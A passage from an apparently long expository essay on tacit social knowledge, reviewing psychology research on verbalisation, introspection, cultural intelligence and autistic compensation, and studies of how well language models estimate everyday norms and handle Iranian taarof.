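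Linda Gottfredson attacked that conclusion in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). She argued that the studies were few and small, and that Sternberg and his colleagues had reported their results selectively. Managers and students at selective universities also differ little in IQ, and a narrow range of IQ scores makes almost any correlation with IQ look weak. She thought the tests measured job-specific knowledge, which people gain through experience and brighter people gain faster. Sternberg published a reply defending his programme.

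Her criticism weakens the claim of a separate practical intelligence more than it weakens the scenarios. Scoring people against insiders is also easier to defend for social norms than for careers. Successful managers can all be wrong about why they succeeded, but insisting on paying is the norm for passengers in Iran if nearly all Iranians expect it.

### When putting things into words does harm

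The best-known evidence against deliberation comes from a study of strawberry jam. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) had 49 students taste five jams that trained experts had ranked from very good to poor. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about an unrelated choice. All the students then rated the jams. The ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking for students who hadn't analysed the jams, and 0.11 for those who had.

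In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some gave reasons for their feelings about the courses, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Timothy Wilson argues that explaining a preference can change it because the reasons people can easily put into words may not be the ones behind it. Someone who loves a Monet painting might, when asked to explain her feelings about it, find it easier to say that haystacks are dull, and then adjust her opinion to fit. On this account, explaining a preference for a can opener should do no harm, since the features people can easily describe are roughly the ones that matter.

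There are reasons to be cautious about the jam study. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have muddled them. In an early version, five students wrote after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too few to be conclusive. The students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons to look consistent. It's also debatable whether disagreeing with an expert about jam is a mistake.

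In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed the last objection by having people judge their own choices. They offered 43 women a free poster, either an art print by Monet or Van Gogh or something more humorous, such as a cat on a rope. Of the women who hadn't given reasons before choosing, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less happy with their choice. The effect seemed to be strongest in women who had taken few art courses, although the sample was too small to be sure.

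In a second line of work, on faces, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber in writing. Those who wrote a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers named this effect verbal overshadowing. Later studies found smaller effects, and Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) organised two large replications with a plan fixed in advance, published as *Registered replication report*.

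| | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Order of tasks | Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, line-up | Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, line-up |
| Fall in correct identifications | 4 points | 16 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.9 to 7.2 points | 12.1 to 20.5 points |

The organisers had used the first task order by mistake, so they ran the second repetition to match the main original experiment. In that repetition, all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction. Describing a face therefore reduces correct identifications, at least when people describe it after a delay and just before the line-up.

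It is less certain that describing the face damages the memory. People who had described the robber were also more likely to say he wasn't in the line-up. He was in every line-up, so this extra caution always counted as an error. In *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*, Brent Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes explain that line-ups of this kind cannot separate a worse memory from greater caution. In *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, Smith and Flowe (2015) used a method that can, and found that people who gave an ordinary description remembered the face less well than people who gave none. They also found that pressing people to describe the face made them more cautious, so both explanations may be partly right.

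Judging people's manner is closer to judging taarof than judging jam is. In *Half a Minute* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1993), strangers watched silent clips of college teachers, each under 30 seconds long. The strangers' impressions predicted the end-of-semester ratings from the teachers' own students. Correlations were above 0.70 for traits such as enthusiasm and confidence, and two-second clips predicted the ratings about as well as longer ones. The students' ratings are themselves impressions, so the result is stronger evidence that first impressions agree with later ones than that they identify good teachers.

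Nalini Ambady later reported in *The Perils of Pondering* (2010) that people who had to think of reasons before rating the teachers were less accurate, while people who had to do a distracting mental task were about as accurate as usual. This result fits the jam study well, but it comes from a small experiment and deserves much less weight than the work on faces.

Quick social judgement also has limits. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who made Ambady's work famous, tried to predict from short videos which marriages would last, and did no better than chance. Researchers who predict this well have learned which details to look for, and they inspect the videos carefully. Most people have had very little practice at forecasting divorce, compared with a lifetime of reading enthusiasm in faces.

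### Does distraction beat deliberation?

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the stronger claim that people make better complex choices if they stop thinking about them. In his experiments, people read many facts about several cars, one at a time. Some then thought about their choice for a few minutes while others solved anagrams. In one study, 60% of those who solved anagrams chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, the rate expected from guessing. Dijksterhuis proposed that unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought.

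Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested this in *On making the right choice* with 399 students, under the conditions that supporters of the theory had identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberating and one after a word puzzle. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

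They also gathered 61 published comparisons of distraction and deliberation. Distraction produced significantly better results in 12 and deliberation in 4, while the other 45 showed no clear difference. The results favouring distraction came from small, imprecise studies. Distraction had a slight average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after a correction for unpublished studies. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no reliable benefit from distraction in medical decisions, for either experienced or novice clinicians.

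This theory's failure doesn't show that deliberation works better, since the two approaches did equally well in the large study. Students who could take as long as they liked stopped after 23 seconds on average, and those who chose correctly had thought for no longer than those who chose wrongly. They all had the same facts, and more time seems to have added nothing once they had formed an impression.

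### Plausible reasons that were not the real ones

Someone who deliberates also produces reasons, which may have little to do with what caused the choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who inspected four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

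In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people who only heard about such experiments guessed the same reasons the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. In a summary quoted in the forum post *The limits of introspection*, they deny that such reports rest on "any true introspection".

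Other psychologists thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that an experimenter detects the effect of position by comparing many shoppers, but no single shopper could observe it in her own case. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to, such as when they talk aloud while solving a problem, but go wrong when asked later about things they never attended to. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later also questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a mental "process", and Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the original claims were too sweeping.

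There is good evidence for the narrower claim that people sometimes give sincere but wrong reasons. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall and colleagues asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain it. The researchers had secretly swapped the containers. Shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the swaps. Otherwise, they explained why they preferred the jam or tea they had turned down. This shows how easily people can produce reasons for a choice they never made, though it doesn't prove that they had no good reasons for their first choice.

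### Who had the knowledge to begin with

| Finding | How well it has held up | Did the people have the tacit knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts decide well by recognition in regular environments | Well, in several professions | Yes |
| People learn patterns they cannot fully state | Well, though what they learn is in dispute | They gained it during the experiment |
| Describing a face lowers identification soon afterwards | Well, though caution may explain part of it | Yes, they had seen the face |
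| Giving reasons worsens preferences | Moderately; the samples were small | Yes, but with few words for it |
| Giving reasons worsens quick judgements of people | Tentative | Yes, from everyday life |
| Distraction beats deliberation | Badly | Mostly not; the experimenter supplied the facts |
| People give plausible but wrong reasons | Well as something that happens; how often is in dispute | Varies |

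Putting things into words mostly harms the judgement of people who know more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler tested this with wine in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996). People tasted a red wine, and some of them described it before trying to pick it out from others. Describing the wine made it harder to recognise for untrained regular drinkers, who had a practised palate but few words for what they tasted. It didn't hurt recognition for trained experts, who had both the palate and the vocabulary, or for people who rarely drank wine, who had neither.

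By analogy, explaining her reply during the ride could harm the Tehran passenger's judgement more than the foreigner's. The same might be true of a model that has encoded taarof but can't describe it well. Researchers have since given several of these tasks to language models.

The foreigner has no trained response that deliberation could disrupt. But the people it clearly helped, such as the statisticians, already knew the rule they needed, and she doesn't know the one she needs. Her reasons for accepting the ride will support one another, and she may feel as sure of her answer as an Iranian would.

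## How do people cope with social rules they never absorbed?

Like the foreigner in the taxi, emigrants, exchange students and managers posted abroad have to deal with rules that the locals learned as children. Many autistic people have to do so in the country where they grew up, among people who assume they already know the rules. Some people in both groups manage well through deliberate effort, but they seldom rely on thinking alone. They also watch others, ask questions and learn from their mistakes, and most studies can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the information people gather in these ways.

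### The four parts of cultural intelligence

In 2003 Christopher Earley and Soon Ang proposed that people differ in cultural intelligence, a general ability to function well in unfamiliar cultural settings. It should help a person as much in Tehran as in Seoul. They divided it into four parts, which Ang, Van Dyne and colleagues turned into a questionnaire in *Cultural Intelligence* (2007). People rate each of its 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

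| Part | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Planning, checking and revising one's ideas about a culture | "I am conscious of the cultural knowledge I apply to cross-cultural interactions." |
| Cognitive | Knowledge of other cultures' norms, practices and institutions | "I know the marriage systems of other cultures." |
| Motivational | Interest and confidence in dealing with other cultures | "I enjoy living in cultures that are unfamiliar to me." |
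| Behavioural | Changing one's speech and manner to suit the setting | "I use pause and silence differently to suit different cross-cultural situations." |

The metacognitive part is closest to a model's inference-time reasoning. A passenger strong in it would remind herself before the ride that politeness may work differently in Iran. She would notice during the ride that a free fare is odd, and revise her ideas about Iranian drivers afterwards.

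The cognitive part mostly covers knowledge that people can state. Its six items are about legal and economic systems, languages, values and religion, marriage, arts and crafts, and the rules for nonverbal behaviour. None is about telling a sincere offer from a token one, so the questionnaire covers almost no tacit knowledge.

### Does checking help when knowledge is held constant?

Someone who plans and checks a lot may also know more. To separate the two, researchers use regression, which estimates how well one part predicts an outcome among people with the same scores on the other parts. A coefficient of 0.2 means people who score one standard deviation higher on that part do 0.2 standard deviations better on the outcome.

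Ang and colleagues ran three studies of this kind. Two later meta-analyses did the same on a larger scale by pooling the results of many studies. *A Bi-Factor Theory of the Four-Factor Model of Cultural Intelligence* (Rockstuhl and Van Dyne, 2018) covered 199 samples totaling 44,155 people. *Cultural intelligence and work-related outcomes* (Schlaegel, Richter and Taras, 2021) covered 80 samples totaling 18,359 people.

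| Source | Outcome | Metacognitive part | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues, 235 US students | Explaining five cultural misunderstandings | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Same, 358 Singapore students | Written solution to a cultural dilemma | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Same, 98 international managers | Written solution to a cultural dilemma | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Same managers | Work on a joint project, as a partner rated it | 0.30 | 0.19 (not significant) |
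| Same, foreign professionals in Singapore | Job performance, as a supervisor rated it | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Rockstuhl and Van Dyne | Judgement in cultural scenarios | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Same | Job performance, as observers rated it | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Schlaegel and colleagues | Job performance, including self-ratings | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The metacognitive part predicts better results in every row, so it seems to help people whose self-rated knowledge is equal, though the effect is mostly small. The large coefficient of 0.47 deserves less weight because Ang and colleagues recruited 103 foreign professionals for that study, but the test statistics they report fit a sample of only about 45 with supervisor ratings.

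The students' task was the most like a model's, because they read about an encounter and answered without being able to ask anyone or watch people's faces. All four parts of cultural intelligence together explained only 5% of the variation in the American students' scores beyond what their other characteristics explained, and 3% in Singapore. General mental ability did not significantly predict either group's scores once cultural intelligence was in the analysis. The students' narrow range of ability may explain part of this. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that good reasoning is enough to work out foreign manners.

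At work, people can check their ideas against other people's reactions. In one of the questionnaire's four metacognitive items, respondents report whether they check the accuracy of their cultural knowledge while interacting with people from other cultures. A manager who agrees with this item may do well because she thinks harder or because she notices a colleague's frown and learns from it, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

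The coefficient for knowledge was negative, though Rockstuhl and Van Dyne had predicted a positive one. It was −0.28 in samples with low average metacognitive scores and 0.04 in samples with high ones. One explanation they offer is "sophisticated stereotyping", in which people know a good deal about a culture but apply that knowledge rigidly. An example would be the visitor who applies the rule for tea to a taxi ride.

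The evidence for this explanation is weak. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne compared the averages of whole samples, which may not reflect how the two parts combine in one person. Knowledge by itself was also correlated with better performance, even in the low-scoring samples (0.11, compared with 0.26 in the high-scoring ones). The relationship turns negative only after the analysis adjusts for the other parts, and Rockstuhl and Van Dyne warn that the adjustment itself may have caused this.

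### Self-ratings and tests of performance

People asked to rate their own cultural skill can be wrong. A visitor misled by a driver's polite smile might sincerely report that she adjusts well to other cultures. People who think highly of themselves may also rate both their cultural skill and their job performance highly, which would inflate the correlation between the two. This is a particular problem for the correlation of 0.47 that Schlaegel and colleagues found between overall cultural intelligence and job performance, because some of the studies they pooled had employees rate their own work.

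Researchers also dispute whether the metacognitive part of cultural intelligence is separate from the other three. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne found correlations of 0.51 to 0.63 among the four parts. Schlaegel and colleagues calculated that the four together explained 19.1% of the variation in job performance, of which the metacognitive part contributed 0.9 percentage points. Varela and Koehler (2018), in *Construct Specification of Cultural Intelligence*, a meta-analysis covering 27,813 people, challenged the standard view that the four parts are distinct. But Rockstuhl and Van Dyne (2023), in *A Bi-Factor Model of Cultural Intelligence*, again found that the metacognitive and behavioural parts add something to a general factor when predicting how observers rate performance. People who call themselves careful about culture seem to do slightly better, but nobody seems to have cleanly separated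 that carefulness from the rest of cultural intelligence.

A review in the *Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* recommends more varied ways of measuring cultural intelligence, according to Oxford Bibliographies' *Cultural Intelligence* (2024). One alternative is to give people a problem and score the answer. In 2015, Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues showed people videos of difficult encounters at work between people from different cultures, then asked them what was going on and what they would do. Peers later gave higher work ratings to viewers who had read the situation better, even after the researchers controlled for how well those viewers had chosen a response. Similarly, in one model from the 2018 meta-analysis, judgement in cultural scenarios predicted observers' ratings of job performance with a coefficient of 0.49, far above the direct effect of any self-rated part of cultural intelligence.

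Sternberg, Wong and Kreisel (2021) gave 114 students both self-report and scenario tests of cultural skill, and concluded that the two measure different, complementary things. The scenario tests are more useful for comparing people with language models, because researchers can give both the same scenarios, and a model's description of its own cultural skill is probably even less reliable than a person's.

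The videos also suggest that skill matters most in reading the situation. The passenger in Tehran has to recognise that the driver's offer is a courtesy, and once she does, choosing a reply is fairly easy.

### Teaching the rule, or learning it from feedback

In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Illinois developed the culture assimilator, a self-study book that teaches people to read such situations before they leave home. Fiedler, Mitchell and Triandis described it in *The Culture Assimilator* (1971). Each assimilator contains short episodes in which a visitor and a local misunderstand each other. After each episode, the reader chooses among several explanations of what went wrong, then turns to a page that tells her whether she chose well and why. If she chose badly, she tries again.

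The Illinois group wrote assimilators for several places, including the Arab countries, Thailand and Iran. An episode about taarof might describe an American who thanks a driver for a free ride and can't understand why he seems put out. The correct explanation would be that the driver had expected her to insist on paying. Tempting but wrong explanations would be that he dislikes Americans or that she should have thanked him more warmly. The American students in the first row of the table above answered similar questions.

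The method involves writing down what locals take for granted, or, in Harry Collins's terms, relational tacit knowledge. Fiedler and his colleagues reported encouraging results from laboratory and field experiments, including one with American teenagers who volunteered in health clinics in Central America.

Cross-cultural training in general also appears to help, though modestly. *Meta-analysis of the impact of cross-cultural training on adjustment, cultural intelligence* pooled 37 samples with 7,040 trainees and found that training had a medium effect on how well people adjusted to a new culture, and small effects on job performance and cultural intelligence. But Ang and colleagues cite the anthropologist Edward Hall, who concluded from his research on foreign service workers that teaching them facts and concepts did little to help them adjust.

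People can also learn a foreign norm without anyone explaining it. In *Experiential Learning of Cultural Norms* (Savani, Morris and colleagues, 2022), participants chose how to act in a series of everyday situations from another country and received feedback on each choice based on that country's norms. Their choices moved towards the local norm with practice, although they could not always say what they had learned. Arthur Reber had found the same kind of learning with letter strings.

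The assimilator covers only the episodes its authors thought of, and its readers still have to recognise a similar case when they meet one. Learning from feedback can teach distinctions that nobody has written down, but it requires many attempts and honest feedback after each. The experiment supplied both, whereas a visitor to Tehran takes a few taxis a week and can't count on polite drivers for honest feedback.

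Both methods give people evidence about the group. The assimilator's readers and Savani's participants improved because someone told them what locals think, and reasoning helped them use that information.

### Autistic adults and the test of the two windows

Autism is a lifelong developmental difference that affects, among other things, how people communicate and interact. Researchers have long linked it to difficulty with theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. Yet many autistic adults pass the standard tests, which ask, for example, where a character in a story will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out. One proposal is that they reason out answers that come to other people without effort.

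Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009) looked for evidence of this in *Mindblind Eyes*. They studied 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors then gave to autistic people without delayed language or intellectual disability, and 17 non-autistic adults. The test used a silent film and an eye tracker:

1. A woman watches a puppet put a ball into one of two boxes. Each box stands below a small window.
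2. She turns away, and the puppet removes the ball.
3. She turns back, and a signal announces that she is about to reach through one of the windows.
4. The eye tracker records which window the viewer looks at before she moves.

A viewer who keeps track of the woman's belief should look at the window above the box where she last saw the ball, and the non-autistic adults tended to do so. The adults with Asperger syndrome showed no clear preference, although they had answered spoken questions about false beliefs as well as the other group did. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults could work out what someone believes when asked, but did not do it spontaneously.

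If that is right, explicit reasoning made up for a missing intuition well enough to pass a test, but only when something prompted the reasoning. A model that defines taarof when asked but then thanks the driver may have a similar limitation.

This method's results have since proved hard to replicate. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat four influential tests of this type, using the original films and a plan fixed in advance. Only one reliably gave the expected result, and it stopped doing so when they removed flaws in its design. People's scores on the different tests should have correlated if the tests all measured the same ability, but they didn't. Most of the people in these replications were not autistic. If non-autistic adults don't reliably look ahead to where a mistaken person will reach, then we can learn little about autism from a failure to do so. Some autistic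 people may still reason out what others intuit, but that idea needs other evidence.

### What compensation achieves and what it costs

Better support comes from research on compensation, in which a person behaves typically by an atypical route. *Good Social Skills Despite Poor Theory of Mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2019) compared 136 autistic adolescents' scores on theory-of-mind tasks with their behaviour in a standard assessment, in which an examiner talks and does activities with the person and rates their behaviour. Some teenagers did badly on the tasks but showed few social difficulties with the examiner. The researchers called them high compensators and compared them with teenagers who did badly on both.

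The high compensators had higher IQs and better executive function, which includes planning and holding back a first response. They also reported more anxiety. Among teenagers who had done well on the theory-of-mind tasks, those with good and poor social behaviour did not differ in these ways. General ability therefore seems to matter most to people who can't rely on intuition, as one would expect if they were reasoning their way through social situations.

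The study can't show that compensating causes anxiety, since anxious teenagers may try harder to fit in. A session with one attentive adult is also easier to manage than a school canteen.

*Compensatory Strategies Below the Behavioural Surface in Autism* (Livingston, Shah and Happé, 2019) reports the social strategies described by 136 adults, of whom 58 had a diagnosis of autism and another 19 considered themselves autistic. It distinguishes shallow from deep compensation. Shallow strategies are fixed rules and scripts, such as preparing topics for small talk or laughing when others laugh. They can get someone through a routine encounter, but fail when the conversation goes somewhere unexpected. Deep strategies involve working out what another person thinks or feels, for instance by comparing the situation with earlier ones. They are more flexible, but take more effort and more accumulated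 knowledge.

Respondents said that compensating had helped them make friends and keep jobs. Many also found it exhausting, and some thought it had delayed their diagnosis or kept them from getting support, because they had seemed to be coping. People can be sincerely wrong about their own thinking, and those who volunteer for a study of compensation are probably more aware of doing it than most. Still, their reports are the best available description of what it is like to use reasoning to do what others do by habit, and they agree with the results from the adolescents.

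The deep strategies look the most like successful reasoning about norms, and they depend on many remembered observations of other people. For example, someone who has watched hundreds of colleagues decline a second slice of cake can reason from those observations.

### Milton's double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure belongs to both, because each has trouble seeing how the other experiences the world. He called this the double empathy problem. The non-autistic person's difficulty attracts less notice because most people share that person's expectations. Milton was objecting to the view that the autistic person is the one who lacks something, which this account has so far taken.

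There is decent evidence that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) filmed people's reactions to small events, such as hearing a joke or a compliment. Non-autistic viewers were worse at guessing what had happened when the person in the film was autistic. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) found that people formed less favourable first impressions of autistic adults than of non-autistic adults from clips lasting a few seconds. The difference disappeared when people judged only transcripts of their speech.

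The stronger prediction, that autistic people communicate better with one another than with non-autistic people, has had mixed results. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people retained as much of it as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains retained less. A larger 2025 study of 311 people by Crompton's group found no such disadvantage. In both studies, autistic people passed information to one another about as well as non-autistic people did, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication.

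Milton's argument applies to any test of social knowledge, because the answer key records one group's expectations. The examiner who rated the teenagers' behaviour used a standard set mostly by non-autistic people. Similarly, a test that marks a passenger wrong for thanking the driver measures how well she follows Iranian norms, and an Iranian who insists three times on paying a London cab driver might fail the equivalent test there. The argument also suggests that the other person can adapt, rather than leaving the one who doesn't fit to think harder. For example, a driver who knows that foreigners take offers literally can tell them the fare.

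### What carries over to a language model

None of this makes language models resemble autistic people. An autistic person has feelings, relationships and preferences about how to be treated, and may understand the norms of other autistic people very well. A model's gaps come from its training, so it may handle the unwritten rules of American offices well and those of a village in Khorasan poorly, a pattern that no theory of autism predicts. The anxiety and exhaustion that people report also have no established counterpart in a model, where a longer reasoning trace mainly adds time and expense.

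A few findings about people seem likely to apply to language models too. Deliberate effort can produce acceptable behaviour without the usual intuition, especially in people with good general reasoning. Fixed scripts fail when the situation changes, so a model that has memorised "insist on paying" should do worse on unusual offers than one that can reason about why people make them. Reading the situation correctly probably matters at least as much as choosing the response.

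People's ways of getting new information carry over to models much less. The foreigner in Tehran can watch what her Iranian friend does at the end of a taxi ride. She can ask him about it, see the driver's face when she gets it wrong, and do better the next day. A model answering a single written question can't watch anyone, and it can ask only if the user is there to reply. If the user corrects it, it can use the correction only for the rest of the conversation. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model examples of how a group behaves or a way to look up customs.

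Without them, a model is most like the students who solved cultural scenarios on paper. Students who said they planned and checked did slightly better than others with the same self-rated knowledge. But metacognitive cultural intelligence also includes knowing when to suspend judgement and look for more cues, which doesn't require knowing the local norm. The foreigner, for example, can tell the driver that she is new to Iran and ask what passengers usually pay.

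## How much social knowledge do language models have, and where does it run out?

A model only has to work out the social rules it doesn't already know. There may be few of these for everyday American manners, since language models predict what Americans find acceptable better than nearly all individual Americans. They are much worse at predicting how such judgements differ between countries, and the models tested on taarof mostly got it wrong.

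### Predicting what Americans find acceptable

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 everyday behaviours, such as reading, singing and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. They asked 555 Americans to rate the resulting 555 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 of them, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario.

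They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario and to write only the number. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the real averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were, on average, further from the real averages than the model's estimates were. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so it made these estimates without writing out any reasoning first.

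Participants could only give whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage. With its answers rounded to whole numbers too, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants. Among three newer models rounded the same way, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. The table shows how far each model was above or below the human average in some of the scenarios GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

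| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

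Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture with everyone else, while three of the models took it to mean reading a book during the service. Mumbling is usually a fault, but in a cinema it's the most considerate way to talk. Films and novels may show a lot of kissing in cinemas but little of how it annoys the people sitting behind. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses. Some of the errors may have more to do with interpreting a three-word phrase than with manners.

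### Is the comparison with people fair?

The models estimated the average rating, while each person rated how appropriate the behaviour was. Someone who hates public kissing might know that most Americans tolerate it and still answer 2.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people asked about appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is, so each rating is a kind of estimate. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for kissing at the movies. The same group has since tested the objection in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, which compared six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the population's average. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme ratings, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong.

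Different people made different mistakes, so averaging many people's estimates cancelled much of the error. Averaging several models' estimates hardly helped, because the models were wrong in the same places. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a norm. The most accurate estimates came from combining people's estimates with models' estimates.

An accurate average can also hide disagreement. If a scenario averages 4.5, everybody might find it borderline, or half the country might find it fine and half disgusting, and a guest would want to know which. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found enough variation within countries to argue against giving each country one fixed norm.

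Finally, a model that rates an act correctly might still do the wrong thing in conversation. So the study is good evidence that text contains most of what Americans collectively think about everyday behaviour, and that models absorb it, but weaker evidence about how models would act.

### Ninety societies

Strimling and colleagues warned that their results might not hold outside the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) checked this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations), each rated from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

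They separately measured the size of the differences between societies and the pattern, meaning which societies are stricter and which more relaxed about a given act. Suppose people in one country rate kissing in a park at +1 and people in another at −1. A model that estimates +0.5 and −0.5 has the pattern right but only half the difference, while one that estimates −1 and +1 has the size right but the pattern backwards.

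The models did badly on both the size and the pattern of differences between societies. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages was 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Both studies tested GPT-5. Its average error was 9% of the scale's length for Americans and 17% across the 90 societies. The scenarios and scales differed, so this comparison is rough.

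A model can be good at the American task and bad at this one because many norms differ much more between situations than between countries. In nearly every country, shouting at a funeral is presumably considered worse than talking in a park. A visitor who knew only her own country's norms would get a lot right abroad but go wrong where the local custom differs, as in an Iranian taxi.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But these default answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

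The survey is an imperfect answer key because it used convenience samples, in which an average of 70% of respondents were students. But students' average ratings were almost identical to those of all respondents, and asking GPT-5 to estimate only students' ratings raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well on values such as belief in God. Unrepresentative samples therefore probably explain only a small part of the models' failure.

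Two of the models wrote reasoning traces before they answered. GPT-5 did so by default, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on every question even at its lowest setting, although the researchers had planned to test it without reasoning. The correlations were 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered directly. After the correction for noise, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were level. Because these are different models, we can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning helps, but reasoning clearly didn't close the gap.

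### How models do at taarof

The taarof benchmark tests behaviour more directly, because the model has to play a part and reply. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenarios like the taxi ride, most of which call for taarof, while in the rest it would be out of place. GPT-4 judged each reply against a description, written in advance, of what Iranians would expect, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios.

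| Who answered | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers (11) | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (11) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians (11) | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models scored about the same as people who had never learned taarof. Their high scores in the last column don't show that they knew when to leave it out, because anyone who always replies directly would do well on those scenarios.

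The models were polite but often failed to follow taarof. They thanked people warmly and accepted their offers, as the foreigner in the taxi did. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Iranian expectations where taarof was called for.

Some of the models' correct answers also had bad reasons. When a woman offered it dinner, GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying, but explained that it was customary for the man to cover the meal. Nobody had told it that it was playing a man, and women are expected to insist too. The non-Iranian participants sometimes made the same mistake.

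The models already had much of the knowledge they seemed to lack. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Twelve worked examples raised Llama 3's score on a set of test scenarios from 37.2% to 57.6%, though the model may have learned some of what it needed from the examples themselves. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version made almost no difference to the larger models' scores, so those words seem to have done little to prompt the models to use what they knew about taarof.

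Llama 3 reached 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score, after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The test scenarios resembled the training ones, so it may have learned the benchmark's twelve topics better than taarof in general. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

### What happens after someone breaks a norm

Knowing a norm includes knowing what happens if someone breaks it, such as whether the driver will complain to a foreigner who accepts the free ride, complain to his friends, or shrug. Researchers use the terms "second-order norms" or "metanorms" for expectations about who should react to a breach and how.

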